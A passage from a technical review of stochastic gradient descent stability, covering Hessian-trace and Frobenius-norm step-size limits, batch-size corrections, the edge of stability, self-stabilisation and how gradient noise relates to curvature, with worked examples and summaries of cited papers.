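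The squared-loss shortcut for measuring the trace already computes ‖gᵢ‖² for each example, so finding the largest of these values and averaging their squares takes almost no extra computation. The averages also provide a check on the Gaussian assumption. For Gaussian gradients, mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴) equals tr(H)² + 2‖H‖F², which would be about 6 here, but the actual value is 1,001.

If only the trace and the number of examples n are known, SGD is guaranteed to be stable only for step sizes up to 2/(n·tr(H)), because no ‖gᵢ‖² can exceed n·tr(H). The limit is exactly this low if one example accounts for the whole trace. H then has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so even an effective rank of 1 does not guarantee a higher limit.

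Mulayoff and Michaeli also give an exact formula for the limit, but in general it requires the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with p² rows. For a single-output model and one example per step, the problem reduces to an n × n matrix K with entries

Kᵢⱼ = (2/n) Σₗ,ₘ gᵢₗgᵢₘgⱼₗgⱼₘ/(λₗ + λₘ).

Here gᵢₗ is the component of gᵢ along the l-th eigenvector of H, and the sum covers the non-zero eigenvalues. SGD is stable at step sizes up to 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K. This calculation is practical for about a thousand examples. Défossez and Bach had derived an equivalent limit for linear regression and conjectured that SGD could diverge at any larger step size. The stability result settles their conjecture for a finite training set and mean-square stability.

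### Models with several outputs

With k outputs, H_i can have up to k non-zero eigenvalues, and its Frobenius norm can be smaller than its trace. The sum of k squares is at least the square of the sum divided by k, so ‖H_i‖F² is at least tr(H_i)²/k. The condition η ≤ 2·tr(H)/mean(‖H_i‖F²) still holds, but it now implies only

tr(H) ≤ 2k/η.

For a ten-class classifier trained with squared loss, η·tr(H) could therefore be as high as 20 before the trace alone proves that single-sample SGD is unstable.

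The linear autoencoder from the previous section, with d inputs, identity weights and no factor of ½ in the loss, shows that the correction is necessary. Let M be the sum of the errors in the two weight matrices. Near the minimum, an update on input x changes M to

M(I − 4ηxxᵀ).

Each row of M follows the LMS update with a step size of 4η, and the rows do not affect one another. For white Gaussian inputs, H in each of these regressions is the identity. The Gaussian condition then gives a limit of 4η = 2/(d + 2), so the autoencoder is stable up to

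η = 1/(2(d + 2)).

Its trace is 4d², so the uncorrected trace condition allows only η ≤ 1/(2d²). With 100 inputs, this is 98 times too strict, because the trace adds up 100 regressions that do not interfere. The corrected condition, with k = d, is η ≤ 1/(2d). For 100 inputs, this bound is 2% above the true limit, and the gap shrinks as d grows.

No correction is needed with the measured Frobenius norms. For squared loss with the factor of ½, ‖H_i‖F² is the sum of the squared inner products between all pairs of output gradients on example i, including each gradient with itself. Without the ½, the sum is multiplied by four. The table compares the resulting condition with the trace condition in the four examples.

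| Example | Gradient descent limit | 2/tr(H) | 2·tr(H)/mean(‖H_i‖F²) | Single-sample SGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter, curvatures 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worked spectrum, Gaussian gradients | 0.02 | 0.00152 | 0.00149 | 0.00149 |
| 1,000 orthogonal gradients, one long | 2 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, 100 white Gaussian inputs | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |

The Frobenius condition works well when the instability involves many directions. Mulayoff and Michaeli expect it to be tight when the per-sample Hessians have similar eigenvalues but point in different directions. They expect the condition along the top eigenvector to be tighter when a few examples create one dominant direction, as the long gradient does. Both conditions are worth computing, using the lower of the two limits. Larger batches raise all of these SGD limits towards the gradient descent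 limit, as the next section explains.

### Experiments on small networks

Wu and Su tested the bound of 2/η on two single-output models, using SGD with one example per step. Both models had far more parameters than training examples. They started from large random weights because a small initialisation could have led training to a flat minimum on its own. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, kept the early steps from diverging. Near convergence the gradients were too short to be clipped, so clipping did not change the stability of the final minimum.

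Their two-layer ReLU network had 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10,100 parameters. It learned from 300 examples labelled by a sum of ten random ReLU units. At η = 0.1, clipping stopped after about 4,000 iterations, and the trace kept falling until it was below 2/η = 20. With other step sizes, the final trace stayed close to 2/η. Ma and Ying's bound allows a trace 10,100 times as large.

The other model was a diagonal linear network with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 parameters, trained on 300 examples. Only three inputs affected the target, each with a coefficient of 1. With SGD, the final trace fell roughly in line with 2/η as the step size η increased, but λmax barely changed. With gradient descent, the trace, the Frobenius norm and λmax all stayed almost constant.

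In the diagonal network, a larger step size also gave SGD a lower test error. The trace is at least about twice the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so SGD can be stable only at solutions where that sum is below about 1/η. This favours solutions that use few inputs, as the true solution does. Gradient descent has no such restriction, and its test error barely changed with the step size.

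These results are good evidence that the trace can determine where single-sample SGD ends up, but both models are well suited to the trace condition. In the ReLU experiment, every input vector had the same length. In both models, the squared length of an output gradient is a sum over many units or inputs, so it varies less between examples. Neither experiment included rare examples with very long gradients.

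Ma and Ying's experiments on image data are less direct. They trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10, and measured the root mean square length of the output gradients. For a network with one output at an interpolating minimum, the square of this length equals the Hessian trace. Larger step sizes and smaller batches tended to give shorter gradients, as the theory predicts, but the experiments do not test the constant 2 in the bound.

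The trace is harder to use as a test of stability for Mulayoff and Michaeli's MNIST digit classifiers. They found that, with batches of one or two images, a condition on errors along a single direction accounted for the whole stability limit over a wide range of step sizes. They chose the direction by searching for the strictest such condition, since the top eigenvector gave a looser one. The instability in these networks was therefore concentrated in one direction, as in the example with the long gradient. The networks also have ten outputs, which raises the bound on the trace to 20/η, so a trace well below it would be weak evidence of stability.

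### Stability in probability

Under stability in probability, which asks only that a typical run converges, SGD can tolerate larger step sizes. The difference can be large when there is one parameter. If the output gradient is Gaussian and the average curvature is λ, the limits are:

| Type of stability | Limit on ηλ |
|---|---|
| Mean-square | 0.67 |
| Of the mean (same as gradient descent) | 2 |
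| In probability | 2.42 |

At ηλ = 2.2, gradient descent diverges, but a typical run of SGD converges. Draws with curvature close to 1/η almost eliminate the error, which more than offsets the increases from other draws.

This advantage can disappear when there are many directions. A single draw corrects the error along only one direction, so it cannot eliminate most of the error. For Gaussian gradients and 100 equal eigenvalues, the limits for mean-square stability and stability in probability differ by only about 0.1%. In the case with one long gradient, the two limits are equal because every draw of the example with that gradient multiplies the error along it by the same factor. Mean-square instability in these cases therefore reflects typical runs, not just a few extreme ones.

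Ziyin and colleagues developed stability in probability mainly to study saddle points, where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. They proved that SGD is unstable there in the mean-square sense from almost every starting point, yet a typical run can still converge to the saddle. Suppose two examples have curvatures −3 and 1 and zero gradient at the same point. The average curvature is −1, so the point is a maximum of the average loss. At η = 0.8, a step on the first example multiplies the error by 3.4 and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.2. A run that draws them equally often therefore multiplies its error by 0.68 every two steps and converges to the maximum. Gradient descent multiplies the error by 1.8 at each step and moves away from the maximum. The trace is negative here, so the trace condition does not predict either behaviour.

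Chemnitz and Engel showed that mean-square stability at an interpolating minimum implies a Lyapunov exponent of zero or less. The converse is false, as the one-parameter case with curvatures 1 and 3 shows. They also proved that the exponent's sign determines which minima SGD can reach, but only for single-output models trained on one example per step. This theorem assumes that the training examples do not split into two groups where every output gradient in one is orthogonal to every output gradient in the other. The case with 1,000 orthogonal gradients violates this assumption, although tilting the gradients slightly would satisfy it.

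Computing the exponent takes more work than computing a trace. Chemnitz and Engel express it through long random products of n × n matrices built from the inner products between output gradients. They leave it to others to measure how the exponent changes during training. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* warns that the exponent is difficult to apply to a particular SGD run beyond the neighbourhood of a minimum, and compares the task to estimating Lyapunov exponents in chaotic systems.

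Mulayoff and Michaeli object that the theory of stability in probability predicts convergence far beyond the gradient descent limit, which did not happen in extensive experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Gilmer and colleagues. The Gaussian calculation suggests one reason: with many equal eigenvalues, even the limit for stability in probability is far below the gradient descent limit. This cannot be the whole explanation for networks like those trained on MNIST, where one direction dominates. Another possible reason in those networks is that SGD strays outside the region where the linear approximation holds.

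## Correcting the verdict for batch size

Averaging gradients over a mini-batch of B examples divides the variance of each update by B. For a single-output model, this raises the trace limit on the step size from 2/tr(H) to about 2B/tr(H). However, no batch size makes SGD stable above the gradient descent limit of 2/λmax. The two limits are equal when B is tr(H)/λmax, the effective rank. If no example has an unusually large gradient, the trace sets the limit when B is well below the effective rank, and λmax sets it when B is well above.

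### The formula for Gaussian gradients

Suppose that SGD draws the B examples independently and that the output gradients are Gaussian with mean zero. The expected squared error after a step depends on products of two per-sample Hessians from the mini-batch. Of the B² possible pairs, B pair an example with itself and contribute the same noise as single-sample SGD. The others pair two independent examples, and on average they contribute what gradient descent would. If sⱼ is the expected squared error along the j-th eigenvector of H, one step therefore changes it to

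(1 − 2ηλⱼ + (1 + 1/B)η²λⱼ²)sⱼ + (η²λⱼ/B) Σₖ λₖsₖ.

Solving for the stability limit in the same way as for single samples gives

Σⱼ (ηλⱼ/B) / (2 − ηλⱼ(1 + 1/B)) = 1.

SGD is stable when the sum is below 1 and every denominator is positive. *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the expected loss to stay bounded, even with noisy labels.

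With B = 1, the denominators become 2 − 2ηλⱼ, as in the single-sample condition. As B grows, each term goes to zero unless its denominator does too. This leaves only the requirement that the denominators be positive, which tends to ηλmax < 2.

Solving the equation takes the whole spectrum, but the trace and λmax are enough for a good estimate. Replacing every λⱼ in the denominators with λmax can only increase the sum, so SGD is stable if

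η < 2B / (tr(H) + (B + 1)λmax).

SGD with batch size B is unstable if the learning rate η is above either 2B/tr(H) or 2B/((B + 1)λmax). The safe limit on η is always at least half the smaller of these two values. The table shows the results for the worked spectrum, which has a trace of 1,313, a λmax of 100 and an effective rank of 13.

| Batch size | Provably stable below | Exact limit | Provably unstable above |
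|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.0072 | 0.0105 | 0.0122 |
| 16 | 0.0106 | 0.0160 | 0.0188 |
| 32 | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0194 |
| 128 | 0.0180 | 0.0197 | 0.0198 |
| Full batch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The limit grows almost in proportion to the batch size B up to B = 8 and barely changes above B = 32. The trace also affects the limit less as B grows. Doubling the number of small eigenvalues raises the trace from 1,313 to 2,313, which lowers the limit by 42% at B = 1, by 3% at B = 32 and by less than 0.1% at B = 128.

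*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) derives the same safe limit and also places the crossover at about the effective rank. The safe limit is the full-batch limit multiplied by B/(B + r + 1), where B is the batch size and r is the effective rank. It therefore reaches 90% of the full-batch limit at a batch size of 9(r + 1), which is 127 for the worked spectrum and about 3,600 for an effective rank of 400.

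Meterez and colleagues describe the two regimes as separate upper limits on η and on η/B, which they call the temperature. They find that mean-square stability and the stability of typical runs are nearly the same for most processes, although mean-square stability is more sensitive to heavy tails.

A larger stable step size does not necessarily mean that training needs less data. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* shows that the best step size is half the stability limit when all eigenvalues are equal. At this step size, with 100 equal eigenvalues, the expected squared error shrinks by 1% per step at B = 1 and by 50% per step at B = 100. The larger batch reaches the same error in a seventieth of the steps but uses 43% more examples.

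### The exact limit for any interpolating minimum

The Gaussian formula needs only the eigenvalues of H because the Gaussian assumption fixes everything else. Mulayoff and Michaeli found the exact limit without that assumption, for any loss and any number of outputs. They track the matrix of second moments, M = E[δδᵀ]. If SGD draws B different examples from a training set of n, one step changes M to

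M − η(HM + MH) + η²[(1 − q)HMH + q·mean(HᵢMHᵢ)], with q = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)).

The weight q is 1 for a single example and 0 for the full batch. It is close to 1/B when the training set is much larger than the batch. Two linear maps describe the step:

- **Progress:** C turns M into (HM + MH)/2.
- **Overshoot:** D turns M into (1 − q)HMH + q·mean(HᵢMHᵢ).

If we write the entries of M as one long vector, C and D become ordinary matrices, with one row for every pair of parameters. SGD is mean-square stable exactly when

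η ≤ 2/λmax(C†D).

Here C† is the pseudo-inverse of C, which inverts C wherever C is not zero. The formula has the same form as the gradient descent limit, with C†D in place of H, and reduces to 2/λmax(H) for the full batch. The proof goes as follows:

1. Each step multiplies the second moments by Q = I − 2ηC + η²D. SGD is stable if Q cannot make any possible M grow. A matrix of second moments has no negative eigenvalues, and this constraint makes the problem hard to solve directly.
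2. The constraint turns out not to matter. Suppose a symmetric matrix gives the largest growth under Q. Replacing its eigenvalues with their absolute values cannot reduce the growth, because the coefficients that multiply pairs of these eigenvalues are sums of squares. The result is a possible M. (Mulayoff and Michaeli rule out antisymmetric matrices with a separate argument.)
3. The largest eigenvalue of Q is therefore at most 1 exactly when η·uᵀDu ≤ 2uᵀCu for every vector u. Flat directions impose no limit, because D is zero wherever C is. Rearranging gives the formula.

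D equals HMH plus q times a term for the variance of the per-sample Hessians. A larger batch reduces q, so it never lowers the limit.

### A mixture of full-batch and single-sample steps

The matrix Q also describes an algorithm that takes a single-sample step with probability q and a full-batch step otherwise. This algorithm has the same stability limit as SGD. On a large dataset, SGD with a batch size of 32 is therefore as stable as gradient descent with about one step in 32 replaced by a single-sample step. Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that even moderate batches bring the limit very close to gradient descent's.

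The batch size SGD needs to approach the gradient descent limit depends on how far its single-sample steps overshoot. In the earlier example with 1,000 orthogonal gradients, one of them long, the exact limit is B/500. At B = 32 this is 0.064, only 3% of the gradient descent limit of 2, and reaching half of that limit takes a batch of 500. The Gaussian formula would put the crossover at a batch of about two, because the effective rank is 2. Mulayoff and Michaeli's guarantee accounts for such cases, since the batch size it requires grows with the variance of the per-sample Hessians.

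A simple safe limit also allows for long gradients. Separating the pairs of examples as before shows that the expected squared distance from an interpolating minimum never increases if

η ≤ 2B / (max(‖gᵢ‖²) + (B − 1)λmax).

In the example, this gives 0.062 at B = 32, close to the exact 0.064. For a model with several outputs, the largest eigenvalue of any per-sample Hessian replaces max(‖gᵢ‖²). *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) assumes a limit of the same form, but with the trace in place of max(‖gᵢ‖²). That version is safe if all the gradients have the same length, but in the example it would allow a step size of 1.9.

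A larger batch also makes SGD fluctuate less around a minimum that does not fit every example. Mulayoff and Michaeli's formulas imply that, for step sizes well below the stability limit, these fluctuations raise the expected loss by about η/(4B) times the mean squared length of the per-sample loss gradients, counting only their components in curved directions. Doubling the batch size halves this extra loss, even where it no longer raises the stability limit.

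### Two cheaper conditions

The matrix C†D is far too large to compute for most networks. Any trial matrix M gives an upper bound on the stable step size, however, and Mulayoff and Michaeli tried two simple ones. The identity matrix, which represents an error spread evenly over all directions, gives

η ≤ 2·tr(H) / [(1 − q)‖H‖F² + q·mean(‖Hᵢ‖F²)].

An error along v, the top eigenvector of H, gives

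η ≤ 2λmax / [λmax² + q·Var(vᵀHᵢv)],

where the variance is over training examples. As with single samples, the Frobenius condition is tighter when the instability involves many directions, and the top-eigenvector condition when a few examples dominate.

Batch size also affects which condition is tighter. For the worked spectrum with Gaussian gradients, the Frobenius condition gives 0.0112 at B = 8, which is 6% above the exact limit, but 0.0365 at B = 32, which is about twice the limit. The top-eigenvector condition gives 0.0067 at B = 1, more than four times the limit, but 0.0188 at B = 32, only 2% above it. The lower of the two is within 11% of the exact limit at every batch size in the table.

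The Frobenius condition also shows that the trace limit does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. In a single-output model, the argument used for single samples limits η to 2/(q·tr(H)), or about 2B/tr(H). With k outputs, the limit is k times as large. For a ten-class classifier trained with squared loss and a batch size of 32, the trace alone therefore proves instability only when η·tr(H) is above about 640.

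### From small to large batches on MNIST

Mulayoff and Michaeli tested their theory on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss on part of MNIST. They started every run from the same large weights, where the nearby minima were too sharp to be stable, and raised the step size gradually to avoid divergence. SGD therefore had to move until it reached a minimum that was just stable. They counted a run as converged once its loss had stayed below 10⁻⁶ for 200 epochs (passes through the training data).

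With small batches, λmax at the final minimum was far below 2/η, but with batches of 32 or more it nearly equalled 2/η over the range of step sizes, as it would for gradient descent. For these networks, measuring λmax is therefore enough to judge a step size when B ≥ 32, but at B = 1 it would make many unstable step sizes look safe.

The number 32 does not carry over to other networks because it depends on how much the per-sample Hessians vary. The experiment used small networks and a dataset without very rare classes. It also pushed SGD to the stability limit on purpose, so it tests where the limit is but not whether ordinary training reaches it.

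### Aligned and orthogonal Hessians

Larger batches help most when the per-sample Hessians Hᵢ overlap little. *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry* (Dexter, Ocejo et al., 2024) summarises this overlap in a single number, the coherence measure σ. It is the largest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix with entries √tr(HᵢHⱼ), divided by the largest eigenvalue of any single Hᵢ. For a single-output model with squared loss, the matrix entries are |gᵢᵀgⱼ|.

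Two extreme cases show what it measures, both with rank-one per-sample Hessians whose non-zero eigenvalue is 1:

- **Aligned:** If all the Hᵢ are identical, every entry of the matrix is 1 and σ = n. Every mini-batch of fixed size has the same Hessian as the full dataset, so SGD is stable up to η = 2 at any batch size, like gradient descent.
- **Orthogonal:** If the gradients are all orthogonal, the matrix is the identity and σ = 1. A mini-batch makes no progress on the examples it leaves out, and its step along each example it includes is n/B times as long as a full-batch step. SGD is stable only up to η = 2B, compared with 2n for gradient descent.

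(The paper prints √n for the aligned case, but an n × n matrix of ones has largest eigenvalue n, and the paper's second theorem and experiments allow values of σ up to n.)

Dexter and colleagues proved that SGD diverges if η is above 2/λmax or above

σ / (λmax·√(n/B − 1)).

Dexter and colleagues assume that each example enters the mini-batch independently with probability B/n, so the batch size varies slightly. For 1,000 orthogonal gradients, their bound is exact at B = 500, where it equals 1,000. At B = 10 the bound is about 100, but the true limit is 20. They acknowledge that there may be room for improvement when the batch is much smaller than the dataset, as it usually is.

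They also take their bound as support for increasing B in proportion to η². This is not a general rule, because the exact limit in the orthogonal case is proportional to B, so the square-root dependence on B comes from the bound rather than from SGD.

In their experiments on quadratic losses with 100 examples, SGD diverged wherever the theorem predicted divergence and converged wherever they had proved convergence. The results also held with mini-batches of fixed size. They did not measure σ in real networks, so it is more useful for understanding the effect of batch size than for checking a particular step size.

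### The trace of the neural tangent kernel

*High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (Agarwala and Pennington, 2024) derives the trace limit by tracking the model's residuals instead of its parameters. For a single-output model, the neural tangent kernel is the n × n matrix with entries gᵢᵀgⱼ/n. Each entry describes how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G (see the section on measurement), so its trace is tr(G).

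Agarwala and Pennington define a noise kernel norm, K, which is 0 for full-batch training and reaches 1 where noise alone makes training unstable. They call that point the stochastic edge of stability. To calculate K, they track the expected squared residual along each eigenvector of the kernel and ignore correlations between eigenvectors. They also give two approximations:

K ≈ (η/B) Σⱼ λⱼ/(2 − ηλⱼ) ≈ η·tr(G)/(2B)

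The sum is the Gaussian formula without the 1/B in the denominators. The trace version also ignores ηλⱼ in the denominators, and it reaches 1 at η = 2B/tr(G). (An appendix to the paper prints it without the 2, which would halve the allowed step size.)

Both approximations underestimate K, so a trace estimate below 1 does not prove stability. For the worked spectrum with Gaussian gradients and B = 32, the trace estimate is 0.38 at the exact stability limit. In the example with one long gradient, single-sample SGD becomes unstable when the estimate reaches 0.002.

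Agarwala and Pennington found similar failures in simulated linear regressions with 100 examples and a batch size of 5. All the estimates worked well when the eigenvalues were similar. When a few eigenvalues dominated, K still predicted the limit, but the approximations were less accurate. When the kernel's eigenvectors were concentrated on a few examples, training became unstable with K well below 1.

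They then trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even digits in 2,500 MNIST images, a problem small enough to compute K exactly. At a batch size of 1 and moderate step sizes, K rose above 1, then fell and settled below it. With larger steps, K stayed above 1 for longer and the loss fell slowly, and the largest steps made training diverge. Among small batches, runs with the same η/B behaved alike, and the lowest final losses came from runs where K ended between 0.6 and 0.8. The largest eigenvalue was a poor predictor of the final loss, even when multiplied by the step size.

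For an 18-layer image classifier (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10, the best test errors came from runs whose median trace estimate, corrected for momentum, was between 0.4 and 0.8. In MLP-Mixer, another image model, the typical estimate varied by only a factor of three across a 128-fold range of step sizes. These results suggest that training itself limits the trace, but they come from networks trained with squared loss. With cross-entropy loss on the much larger ImageNet dataset, the threshold was around 2 instead of 1.

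The estimate worked with the trace of the kernel but not with the trace of the full Hessian. In ResNet-18, weight decay dominated tr(H). Even without the weight-decay term, the residual term made tr(H) vary wildly during training. Away from a minimum, tr(G) is therefore the better trace for small-batch SGD.

### Slower sharpening with small batches

In full-batch training, λmax often rises until it reaches about 2/η, a process known as progressive sharpening. It rises less when batches are small, which Agarwala and Pennington call conservative sharpening. They studied it in a model whose outputs are quadratic functions of the parameters, with random residuals and random second derivatives.

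In this model, gradient noise slightly raises the curvature eigenvalues at first, by an amount proportional to 1/B, but slows their later growth. The slowdown for each eigenvalue λ is proportional to λ^(3/2), so it is strongest for the largest ones. In simulations, λmax rose faster at first with small batches but levelled off sooner.

Noise can therefore limit the growth of λmax while many smaller eigenvalues keep adding to the trace. This would explain how small-batch training can reach the trace limit while λmax is still far below 2/η. The calculation covers only the start of training and assumes the residuals are unrelated to the gradients, which stops being true as the network learns. The ResNet-18 runs still fit the explanation, since ηλmax stayed below 2 at all but the largest step size, while the trace estimate of K was often close to 1.

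## Judging stability while training is under way

The limits in the previous sections apply near a minimum. For most of a training run, the gradient is not zero, the Hessian has negative eigenvalues and the curvature changes from step to step. The trace measured at one step therefore describes the curvature only at that point. It can help show whether small oscillations around the training path would grow if the curvature stayed the same. But growing oscillations change the curvature, so they need not end in divergence.

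### The edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) showed that full-batch gradient descent keeps training after progressive sharpening has brought λmax to about 2/η. λmax then hovers there, and the loss fluctuates over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent would diverge if λmax were above 2/η.

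At the edge of stability, ηλmax is about 2, so η·tr(H) is about twice the effective rank. This gives 26 for the worked spectrum and several hundred for a network whose effective rank is in the hundreds. A run that is training well can therefore fail the trace condition by a wide margin for most of its length. If the condition holds and H has no sizeable negative eigenvalues, λmax has not yet reached 2/η.

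λmax often settles slightly above 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, report full-batch training in which it settled at about 208 when 2/η was 200. Lee and Jang gave a partial explanation in 2023. They found that the quantity that settles at 2/η is the curvature along the gradient, which equals λmax only when the gradient lines up with the top eigenvector and is otherwise smaller.

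### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained in 2023 why training need not diverge when λmax exceeds 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector v, and let y = λmax − 2/η. One step multiplies x by 1 − ηλmax = −(1 + ηy), so the oscillation grows while y is positive.

A quadratic approximation stops there. The next term in the expansion of the gradient comes from the cubic part of the loss and equals x²/2 times the gradient of λmax. Each step therefore also moves the parameters towards lower λmax, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation. The two quantities follow

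xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2).

Here α is the rate at which the ordinary gradient raises λmax, and β is the squared length of the part of λmax's gradient perpendicular to v. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, λmax starts to fall. When λmax drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and λmax begins to rise again.

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) obtains the same cubic term by averaging the gradients at the two ends of an oscillation. The large components along v cancel, leaving the push towards lower curvature. The paper's continuous-time model, built on this average, reproduced the loss spikes and the movements of λmax in a small image transformer trained by full-batch gradient descent.

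The two-parameter model from the section on linear networks, with the loss ½(uw − 1)², shows self-stabilisation. At η = 0.5, a minimum is stable only if its trace, which equals its λmax, is below 4. The minimum at (2, 0.5) has a trace of 4.25. If gradient descent starts at (2, 0.55), the residual changes sign at each step and its magnitude grows from 0.1 to 0.2 in 11 steps. The oscillation also brings the two weights closer in size, which lowers the curvature, and the run converges to a minimum with a trace of 3.76.

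Self-stabilisation only works if there is a flatter region to move to. No minimum of this model has a trace below 2, so none is stable when η is above 1. The mechanism also acts on λmax rather than the trace, so in full-batch training the smaller eigenvalues can keep growing until they reach 2/η.

### The expected change in loss over one step

For SGD, write the mini-batch gradient as ∇L + ξ, where ξ is noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. To second order in η, the expected loss after one step is

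L − η‖∇L‖² + ½η²∇LᵀH∇L + ½η²·tr(HΣ).

The first three terms are what gradient descent would give. The last is the average of ½η²ξᵀHξ, and its size depends on how the noise lines up with the curvature:

- If the noise is isotropic, with the same variance s² in every direction, tr(HΣ) is s²·tr(H).
- If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so that Σ = cH, it is c‖H‖F².

*Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this expansion to explain why weight decay helps when applied to some of the scaling parameters in language models. In the paper's simplified model, weight decay stops λmax, the trace and the Frobenius norm from growing without limit.

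It is tempting to call a step size unstable when the expected loss stops falling. Setting the change to zero gives

E[g_BᵀHg_B] / ‖∇L‖² = 2/η

where g_B is the mini-batch gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano call the left-hand side Gradient-Noise Interaction and show that it is close to 2/η whenever SGD oscillates around a steady level, for whatever reason.

The paper's example has one parameter x and the loss ½(x − aᵢ)² on training example i, where the targets aᵢ have variance 1. Every training example has curvature 1, so SGD is stable up to a step size of η = 2 at any batch size. With one training example per step, x fluctuates around the minimum with variance η/(2 − η), because the training examples have different minima. If we average the squared gradients over the run, the ratio is exactly 2/η for every stable step size. At η = 0.1 it is 20, which suggests that training is at its stability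 limit, although the step size could be 20 times larger.

A loss that has stopped falling is therefore weak evidence of instability under SGD. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also makes this point. Andreyev and Beneventano suggest changing the step size to see whether noise or curvature drives the oscillation. With a larger step size, an oscillation driven by noise widens and then settles again, whereas one driven by curvature makes the run jump to another region.

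### Loss stability

Wu and Su get a more useful condition from the noise term by looking at regions where the loss is already small. With squared loss, the noise fades as the model fits the data, so they write its covariance as 2L·S, where S describes its shape. The gradient descent part of a step cannot take the loss below zero. Ignoring terms of order η³, which vanish for a quadratic loss, this gives

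E[L(θₜ₊₁)] ≥ η²·tr(HS)·L(θₜ).

If tr(HS) stays above 1/η², the expected loss grows exponentially and SGD leaves the region. With one example per step, S is approximately G if the size of the residuals is unrelated to the output gradients. H is also close to G when the loss is small, so the condition for staying becomes

‖G‖F ≤ 1/η.

Wu and Su allow for imperfect alignment between noise and curvature by dividing the right-hand side by √μ₀, where μ₀ is a lower bound on tr(GS)/‖G‖F². With B examples per step, the noise variance falls by a factor of B, so the bound rises by a factor of √B. They call this condition loss stability.

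Loss stability does not require a nearby minimum, so it can apply to a run that moves through a low-loss region without converging. Wu and Su cite earlier experiments in which a Frobenius-norm bound held throughout training. But the bound is a weak test because it ignores the loss left after the gradient descent part of the step, so it detects only noise strong enough to replace the whole loss in one step. For the worked spectrum, where ‖H‖F is 132.5, it rules out only step sizes above 0.0075, five times the trace limit for single-sample SGD. The Frobenius bound was also much looser than the trace limit in Wu and Su's own small models.

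### How gradient noise relates to curvature

Many analyses assume that the noise covariance is proportional to H. For cross-entropy loss, the usual argument for this requires the model's predicted probabilities to match the distribution of the labels. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that with fixed labels, such a match would require infinitely large weights. They also note that the two matrices have different units. Doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples the noise covariance, so the constant of proportionality has to depend on the loss, as it does in Wu and Su's 2L·S.

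Zhang and colleagues instead find that the noise covariance is approximately proportional to the average of H_i², where H_i is the Hessian for sample i and H is the average of the H_i. In a fully connected layer, replacing one input with another of the same class has the same effect as a small change to the weights, so they can express the difference between two mini-batch gradients using the per-sample Hessians.

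They then fitted a power law, λ^γ, to the noise variance along the 1,000 sharpest eigenvectors, and proved that such an exponent must lie between 1 and 2 near a minimum where no H_i has a negative eigenvalue. The measured exponent was close to 1 for squared loss and about 1.4 for cross-entropy. The difference seems to come from the examples with the sharpest curvature, which under cross-entropy also tend to line up with the sharpest directions of H. Replacing each example's largest eigenvalue with the average brought the cross-entropy exponent down towards 1 but barely changed the squared-loss exponent.

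The table shows what these exponents would mean for the example spectrum, which has a largest eigenvalue of 100 and 100,000 small eigenvalues of 0.01.

| Noise variance along an eigenvector | Noise term proportional to | Share from λmax | Share from the small eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | tr(H) | 8% | 76% |
| Proportional to λ | ‖H‖F² | 57% | 0.06% |
| Proportional to λ^1.4 | Σ λᵢ^2.4 | 65% | 0.002% |

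This is good evidence against using the trace to predict the change in loss over a single step, but it has two gaps. The fits cover single fully connected layers, and Zhang and colleagues found no common power law across layers. The fits also cover only the sharpest directions, and in a large network most of the trace may come from the other directions.

### How the trace returns over many steps

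Noise in flat directions decays very slowly, so the trace limits single-sample SGD at a minimum of the loss even if noise affects it mainly through the sharpest directions.

When ηλ is small, the variance of the parameters along an eigenvector falls by a fraction 2ηλ at each step and gains η² times the noise variance. It settles at η/(2λ) times the noise variance. If the noise variance is cλ, this is ηc/2 in every direction, whatever the curvature. The spread of the parameters is therefore isotropic even though the noise is not, and it raises the expected loss by

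(ηc/4)·tr(H).

For single-sample SGD with squared loss, c is about 2L, so the extra loss is about η·tr(H)·L/2. When η·tr(H) reaches 2, the extra loss is about L, the same as the loss that produced the noise. This is the trace limit from the section on single-sample SGD.

The spread along an eigenvector takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps to build up. At η = 0.0015, that is about three steps for the eigenvalue of 100 in the worked spectrum, but about 33,000 steps for the eigenvalues of 0.01. The curvature may change a great deal in that time. When most of the trace comes from small eigenvalues, it is therefore likely to overstate the effect of noise early in a run.

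The spread also affects where training goes. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters over many runs of SGD. If C is the covariance of the parameters, the mean moves downhill on

L + ½·tr(CH).

An isotropic C pushes training towards a smaller Hessian trace. In full-batch training at the edge of stability, the spread is along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, so the push is towards a smaller λmax. The equations therefore reproduce self-stabilisation.

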